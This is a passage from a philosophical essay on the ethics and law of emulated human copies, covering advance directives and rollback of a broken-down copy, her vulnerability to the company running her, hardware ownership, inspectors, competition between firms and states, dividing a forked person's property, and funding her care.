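Suppose doctors move the collapsed copy into a virtual house by the sea. She is still confused, but she enjoys the view and asks every day for a friend she made in month 20. She begs the doctors not to roll her back. But before the fork, Ines signed an advance directive, a document setting out what should happen if someone can no longer make their own decisions. In it she asked for any copy who broke down to be rolled back to her last sound checkpoint.

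The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Doctors should follow the patient's advance directive if there is one. If there isn't, a surrogate should work out what the patient would have chosen, which is called *substituted judgment*. If nobody can tell, the surrogate should go by the patient's *best interests*, which usually means things that nearly everyone wants, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

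Dworkin defends following the directive. He returns to the Jehovah's Witness, but this time the accident that makes the man need blood has also deranged him, and he begs for a transfusion. The doctors expect him to recover his sanity and be appalled if they gave him one. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate the man's *precedent autonomy*, Dworkin's term for a person's right to control what happens to her after she can no longer decide. He extends this right to permanent dementia and admits that the result is austere, since doctors might have to let someone die who very much wants to live.

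The best-known test of Dworkin's view is the case of Margo, a real woman with advanced dementia. A medical student who visited her called her "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had refused anything beyond palliative treatment if she developed dementia. He thinks her doctors should respect that refusal even though she now enjoys her life.

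The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She thinks doctors should give priority to the patient's present interests, partly because a healthy person may badly misjudge what life with dementia will be like. A related argument in the encyclopedia is that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is hard to see why her past interests should settle it. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* challenges Dworkin's own principle, arguing that respecting someone's autonomy requires others to honour only her current desires.

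Agnieszka Jaworska's position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* fits the collapsed copy well. Dworkin thinks that people with serious dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska replies that he combines two abilities, valuing something and acting on that value in a complicated world, and that a person can lose the second but keep the first. A woman with Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family when she is too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter. Other people can help her arrange it. If she once refused life-prolonging treatment because she prized her independence above everything, her present attachment to her family should now count for more than that refusal.

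The copy can't organise a meeting with her friend, but if she understands who he is and would miss him, she still values him. On Jaworska's view, that gives her a strong claim against a rollback, because the woman restored from month 18 would never have met him. If all she had left were moments of pleasure and fear, Jaworska's argument wouldn't help her. Dresser's still would, and so would Dworkin's own view that people with dementia keep a right to decisions in their best interests, at least where no directive conflicts with it.

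Ines's directive is also weaker than Margo's would have been. Dworkin assumes that the person with dementia is the same person who signed. He admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia, because the healthy person would then be controlling somebody else's life. With a copy, there is doubt from the first day about whether she is the person who signed. Ines also signed before the training began, and the copy then spent nearly two years as a sane adult who could have made her own decision.

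The company should therefore ask each copy, when she ratifies her role, to adopt, change or cancel the directive. The decision would then be her own, regardless of who she is. She should review the directive every few months, since by month 20 she would know far more about the machine and have more to lose in a rollback.

Even a directive she had written herself would justify some remedies better than others. The deranged Witness will recover and be able to say whether the doctors did right, and so will a copy who goes through treatment. After a rollback, only the successor can comment. She may well approve, since she owes her renewed life to it, but the copy who begged the doctors not to do it is no longer there to agree.

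### Letting a copy bind herself

Some psychiatric patients expect to refuse help when they most need it. *Self-binding directives* let them consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. The directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. They suit illnesses that come and go, such as bipolar disorder. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023). A comparison of research in three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that psychiatric advance directives in general have significantly reduced involuntary admissions to hospital.

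According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. If a copy writes a similar directive, an independent assessor, not a company manager, should sign it with her. It should describe exactly the circumstances in which she can't revoke it, so that nobody could use it against her on an ordinary bad day.

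The hardest part is knowing when the directive applies. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a study of patients in the United Kingdom, describes the main concern as making sure that someone's capacity to decide really is impaired when doctors step in early. The company would have an added incentive to want a copy judged to lack capacity, because her refusal would then no longer stop the company. If the assessors are in doubt, they should treat her as able to refuse.

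People with bipolar disorder can also draw on earlier episodes when they write a directive, but a copy who has never broken down has to guess about her future, much as Margo would have had to. She could reasonably bind herself to rest, treatment, a move out of the machine or a short pause, because she could complain afterwards if she had been wrong. She should not be able to bind herself irrevocably to deletion or a long rollback. If her directive asked for either, the doctors should give her wish serious weight but not carry it out while she was pleading with them to stop.

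If the copy had left no directive, her doctors might consider waking the month-18 checkpoint and asking her what she would want, which is impossible with human patients. Substituted judgment would then rest on an actual answer instead of a guess, but waking her would create another person, who would have a stake in the result if the company had hardware for only one of them. She also wouldn't know about the friend. The doctors would do better to consult the first copy, who has been through the whole training and is already alive. Dworkin would treat her answer only as evidence of what was good for the patient, because precedent autonomy requires a decision that the patient really made.

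No document can cover every kind of breakdown in a body that nobody has lived in before. The US President's Council on Bioethics thought advance planning was useful but that no legal instrument could replace wise and loving choices made on the spot. It thought naming someone trustworthy to make those choices was more valuable. The copy could name her friend from month 20, the first copy, or both.

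Whoever she names should start with her current condition. She is out of the machine, she has some pleasure in her days, and she has said clearly that she doesn't want a rollback. The doctors should go on treating her and let her see her friend. If she gets worse and nothing relieves her, they can pause her until they have something new to try.

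## Setting rules that protect a copy from its makers

Doctors can do little for a sick copy if the company that runs her switches off her machine. The company may promise pauses, treatment and a decent retirement in Ines's contract, but the copies will need somebody who can make it keep those promises.

### Being at someone's mercy

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that this dependence is a moral problem in itself, even if makers learn to prevent needless suffering. He takes a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

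1. B lacks something she needs in order to flourish.
2. She can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski makes this a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less badly, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. A copy of Ines would be near the most vulnerable extreme in all three respects. Only the company can supply her running time, she can't think at all without it, and the company can stop supplying it at any time.

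An emulated adult may depend on others for her whole life, and nobody could have asked her beforehand whether she accepted that. Small children depend on their parents almost as completely, but they grow out of it. Airline passengers trust others with their lives, but they choose to, and the flight ends. Ratification doesn't remove the copy's dependence, because somebody else still runs her mind whether she accepts the seabed job or refuses it.

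Chomanski uses two imaginary cases to work out when anyone may impose such dependence. In both, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also hide a device in the child's body that can change her personality or kill her, and a man named Balthasar will control it. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo will never develop. In the first case, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it. In the second, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy hurting others, and Chomanski thinks the genie and Balthasar would both be acting wrongly because of how people will use the same device.

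Real people are neither perfectly good nor wholly bad. Chomanski concludes that whether anyone may create an emulation depends largely on how those with power over it are likely to behave, and that good institutions can improve their behaviour by making it in their interest to behave well. He adds that inspectors and lawmakers are ordinary people too, so an institution that relies on them being exceptionally virtuous will fail.

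His verdict on the just world is open to dispute. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person under someone else's arbitrary power is unfree even if that power is never used against her, as a slave is unfree even with a kind master. On their view, the child has a complaint in both worlds, and so does a copy with a considerate employer. This gives some support to taking power away from the company, in addition to rewarding it for using its power well.

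### Owning the machine

Sandberg would reduce that power. In a passage Chomanski quotes, he proposes strict privacy for emulated people, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". He also suggests encryption and tamper-resistant machines. A company could then dismiss a copy, as it can a human worker, but could not switch her off.

A copy can own a machine only if the law treats her as a person. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) considers whether AI systems should have legal personality for practical reasons, such as accountability, or for moral ones, and finds neither sufficient yet. The moral reasons are much stronger for an emulated human. Even so, Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss how the law might deny personhood to uploaded minds that were as conscious and capable as living people. Until the law recognised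 her, an independent trust could hold the machine for her.

Owning her machine wouldn't by itself make her safe. The machine needs electricity, cooling and a building, and a company that supplies all three could still stop her by cutting them off. If she bought the machine on credit, the lender could repossess it, so the law would have to forbid creditors from taking a machine while somebody is running on it. A thief could also copy her data without taking the machine. Bostrom and Shulman say this kind of piracy can amount to kidnapping.

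Nobody knows how well engineers could prevent such thefts. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation technology openly would probably make it safer if computers can be made secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure. The value of tamper-resistant hardware also depends on how secure computers can be. Such hardware could lock out a copy's doctors, so while she is well she would need to leave a key with someone she trusts.

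### Licences, review boards and inspectors

Other remedies let the company keep the machine but restrict what the company may do. A licensing authority could vet makers before they create anyone. Some philosophers have proposed a similar licence for parents, and critics reply that politics would distort the standards. Chomanski expects the same to happen with emulations, especially if creating them brings money or prestige. Companies that want licences would care a lot about who grants them, while most voters would hardly notice.

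A review board, like those that approve medical experiments, could instead judge each project. In Ines's case, it could insist that the company train one copy first and set aside money for any copies who refuse. Chomanski objects that there is little solid evidence that existing boards protect the people in experiments, partly because researchers lack workable ways to measure that protection. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the boards fail. A clearer limitation is that approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the company follows it.

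Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers, because somebody could imprison, mistreat or murder a person inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They model this on the services that protect children from abuse. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind with full access who reports only whether a crime is taking place, then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works.

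If the inspector is an emulated person, discarding those memories rolls her back, so she would lose every hour she spent at work. She would need the same protection from excessive rollback as the people she inspects. She would also be bad at noticing a slow decline, because she couldn't compare a copy in month 15 with the same copy in month 9. She could leave a sealed record of a few measurements of the copy, such as sleep and attention, for the next visit.

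Encryption that keeps thieves out of a copy's mind would also keep inspectors out, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that it may make some things easier to hide. A copy who holds the key can let an inspector in, but a company that holds it could conceal a copy whom nobody else knows about, although Chomanski suggests that energy use might reveal a secret laboratory.

Chomanski doubts that child protection is a good model. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from mandatory reporting or official investigations, and anecdotal reports of officials abusing their position. He also objects that ordinary people would have to enforce Sandberg's ownership rule, and that if we could trust them to put emulations first, we might as well trust the makers. This last objection goes too far, because an inspector who is no more virtuous than the company's managers may still be more reliable,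 since she gains nothing when a repair finishes on time.

### Agencies that compete for customers

Chomanski's own proposal is to let emulated people choose who protects them. He assumes that they could earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Firms would compete to provide it, and dissatisfied customers could switch. Each firm would also have a reason to monitor how well its rivals protected their customers, since it might win over those who were poorly protected. If emulations could choose their citizenship, governments could also compete by offering good conditions in return for taxes.

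This might work for a healthy copy with a good income, provided that her agency can reach her. An agency can't move her off the company's machine without the company's consent or a court order. Competition between agencies therefore still depends on honest judges and police, and Chomanski has given reasons not to assume they will be honest.

The copy who collapsed in month 24 is harder to protect. She can't earn anything, compare agencies or tell whether hers is neglecting her. Because she won't leave, her agency can save money by doing as little as possible. Chomanski sees this problem with emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or easily communicate their choices. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep some of the damages. This would give people a financial reason to look for abuse, but also to hope they find it. He imagines that makers' liability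 insurers might limit this temptation.

Lawsuits would help the collapsed copy if somebody mistreated her, but she needs decades of care even if nobody does. In a footnote, Chomanski says that if emulation preserves identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure. Ines could do something similar by choosing an agency for each copy before the fork, and each copy could keep or change it when she ratifies her role. The company should pay the fees in advance into a trust that it can't touch. If a copy later becomes too ill to choose, the friend she has named should be able to dismiss the agency for her, so that it still risks losing her business if it neglects her.

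Even a healthy copy might be unable to afford protection. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages for each type of job would have to fall to the cost of an emulation's hardware, plus a share of the training costs and whatever extra is needed to make two workers compete. If hardware were cheap, a copy earning that wage would have little left to pay an agency to protect it.

### Why competition strains every rule

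Shulman argues that in an unregulated market, the emulations most willing to be deleted would outcompete the rest, because their employers could use rollback and selection without objections. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage of this kind is decisive. To use invented figures, suppose a machine rents for 100 a week and an ordinary copy earns 102. A lineage that is 5% more productive earns about 107 per worker and can bid the rent up to 106. The ordinary copy can no longer afford to run, even though her work is as good as before.

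A country could forbid such practices, but Shulman expects the economic cost to be large. He considers economies that double every few weeks. If two countries' economies started at the same size, and one doubled every four weeks while the more protective country's doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. The protective country might then drop its rules or come under the other's influence. Shulman adds that self-sacrificing superorganisms could also take greater risks in war, since they could replace even 90% of their members.

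Ordinary punishments might not work on such groups either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threatening individual members won't deter those willing to die for the group, so courts might have to penalise the group's goals or its creators.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman overestimates the benefits of shared values and underestimates their drawbacks. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small teams but much less in nations, which suggests that loyalty is hard to maintain on a large scale. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. If copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, and a group that keeps returning to one standard copy would lose much of that innovation. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being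 copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for itself.

This is a good reply to the claim that devoted clans would take over the world, but it does little to protect the copy. Under Hanson's contract, she dies when her money runs out, and she agreed to this only in the sense that Ines did. Hanson accepts that the contract would select somewhat for people who accept such deals peacefully, though less than a superorganism would need. The dispute over docile workers was about whom owners would choose to copy, whereas this selection would come from the market, even if every owner preferred to be kind.

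Shulman's solution is global coordination. Rival countries could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's territory, and regularly restore the inspectors to saved states so that they couldn't pass on secrets. He warns that the same methods could support a permanent totalitarian state. A worldwide authority would also leave a mistreated copy with nowhere to go, the danger Chomanski's agencies are meant to reduce. But if companies can move as freely as copies, they will go wherever the rules are weakest. Chomanski admits he isn't sure how to prevent this race to the bottom.

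One partial solution is to let copies move freely but apply the rules wherever companies sell the copies' work. Ines's copies would repair pumps in a coastal country's waters, and that country could admit only machines whose operators have independent inspectors and guarantee the copies' care. A company could still train its copies abroad, but it would have to follow the rules to keep the contract. This would be much harder to enforce for office work, which a company can send anywhere over a network.

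### Dividing one life among five people

A fork also raises legal questions that no existing contract answers. Sandberg asked Live Science whether a contract would apply to both branches if one party is copied, whether all copies would be guilty of what the original did before the copying, and whether each would start with an equal share of the property. *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, a 1997 post to a futurists' mailing list, describes a story in which an amoeba-like alien escapes punishment by dividing, and both halves plead innocence and point out that they are under age. The post proposes that copies divide their possessions equitably or pool them, and renegotiate commitments such as marriage.

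The law could treat a copy as the same person as the original or as a new one. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* explains that an emulation who counts as the same person would take over all the original's rights, fortune and debts. That may work for one successor, but not if five people count as Ines. If she has savings of 50,000 and owes 20,000, all five could claim the same 50,000, and her creditors could demand 20,000 from each of them, or 100,000 in total.

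If the copies are new people, they start with no debts and no savings, although each remembers earning the money. Rothblatt (2025) notes that the law recognises a new person only through birth, but argues that maternal birth isn't the only way to be born. The law could therefore date a copy's birth from the fork, but it would also have to treat her as an adult from that day, or she would be too young to sign or refuse a contract.

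Dividing Ines's money equally would give each branch 10,000 in savings and 4,000 in debt. Ines would be poorer for helping the company, and each copy would have very little. It would be better for Ines to keep her savings and debts and for the company to give each copy 30,000, which matches her net worth and costs 120,000 in total. Ines should agree to the whole division before the fork, because at that point she has to find every branch's share acceptable.

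| Before the fork | Afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and debts | The original keeps both, and the company gives each copy an equal net sum | The company profits from the fork |
| Employment contract | It binds only the original | The copies have other work |
| Promises of secrecy | They bind all five | All five know the secrets |
| Damages owed for a past wrong | All five are liable, but the victim collects only once | Forking should neither cancel the debt nor multiply it |
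| Marriage | It continues with the original unless everyone involved agrees otherwise | The spouse didn't marry five people |
| Children | The original keeps custody, and copies may ask for contact | The children's interests come first |
| Stored checkpoints | They get a share only if someone starts them | A record has no needs, but a person does |

The rule on damages fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related copies may share some responsibilities, just as a person is responsible for what she did last year. The rule shouldn't cover what a branch does after the fork, when the other branches can no longer influence her.

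No rule can make the family arrangements painless. A copy may remember raising a daughter who sees her as a stranger, or love a husband who wants only the original. Ines should discuss this with her family before she agrees to be copied, because they may be more willing, or much less willing, to welcome a copy than she assumes.

Voting by copies is a problem for society more than for the family. Four extra voters would hardly matter, but a company could copy thousands of people who share its politics. Bostrom and Shulman say that if makers can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate copying. Regulating copying is fairer to copies like Ines's, who didn't choose to exist and have as much at stake in the law as anyone.

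### Paying for care and leaving the job

The company should pay for a failed copy's care because it profits from the work and controls the training. Ines shouldn't have to pay, because paying would give her a reason to hope for cheap treatment. If taxpayers paid, companies could make as many risky copies as they liked. Bostrom and Shulman note that even a universal basic income would soon require limits on reproduction if people could be copied quickly.

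The company has to set the money aside before the fork, because it might later go bankrupt. Suppose invested money earns 2% a year above inflation. A fund worth 50 years of care could then support one copy indefinitely. At the invented 5% breakdown rate, the expected cost is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 years of care per copy and 10 years for all four. But a fund that size couldn't support even one failed copy indefinitely, and if a shared weakness broke all four, they would need a fund worth 200 years of care.

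An insurer that covered copies of many unrelated people could charge each company close to the expected cost of care, and would have a reason to demand good training and independent check-ups. But once a copy had broken down, the insurer could save money by running her very slowly, so the policy should guarantee that she runs at human speed and can choose her doctors. If the premium were spread over ten working years, it would add the cost of three months' care to each year of a copy's work. A company that went uninsured could undercut the others, so the law should require insurance before any copy is started.

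A copy must also be free to leave the job at any time, without repaying the cost of her training. Caplan predicted that most emulations would be slaves if there were no "moral or legal barriers" (Econlib, 2016). The right to leave is the most important such barrier. The company could reasonably ask for enough notice to make a half-finished repair safe, but not for months of work.

If only the company's machines can run the copy, she can't use her right to leave without being switched off. The company should therefore store her in a format that other hosts can run, pay for the move, and delete its own checkpoints of her unless she asks it to keep them. She will also need a body she can live in and enough money to look for other work.

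The company may complain that she is leaving with skills it paid for. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might restrict individual digital minds from selling valuable intellectual property they embody, so that firms still have a reason to invest in training. Such a rule could stop her from selling a thousand copies of her trained mind to a competitor. It shouldn't stop her from repairing pumps for that competitor herself, since human workers may generally work for a competitor. It also wouldn't entitle the company to copy her again without her consent.

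### Existing frameworks

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on whole brain emulation, has published an *Ethics Framework* that, as of August 2026, has four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation wants these questions settled before the technology matures, including who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing. The framework is an outline and gives no rules for forking a person, retraining her or paying for her care. The foundation calls it a living document and invites public comment. The foundation's ethics department also has a form on its site, *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*, for registering ethical concerns, and promises to review each one.

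More detailed rules exist for digital duplicates, which imitate some of a person's features without emulating a brain. One example is DigiDan, a program that answered questions in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose that it is permissible to create and use a duplicate if five conditions hold:

1. The person it imitates has given informed consent and can withdraw it.
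2. The duplicate has at least some positive value.
3. People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

They offer these as sufficient conditions, so a duplicate that fails one might still be permissible. A later paper, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, also argues for treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts, with safeguards proportionate to the possible harm.

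On a careless reading, copying Ines could meet all five conditions. She has consented, the repairs are useful, the customers know who is operating the machine, the company has a safety plan, and nobody needs the original on the seabed. But none of the conditions requires anyone to ask the copies. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which Danaher and Nyholm assume probably has no experiences. For an emulated person, their safeguards would become dangerous. Dennett could withdraw his consent and have DigiDan switched off, but if Ines did the same, she would end four lives. Danaher and Nyholm also consider a "kill switch" as a way to keep control of a duplicate, which for a copy of Ines would be the device in Balthasar's hand.
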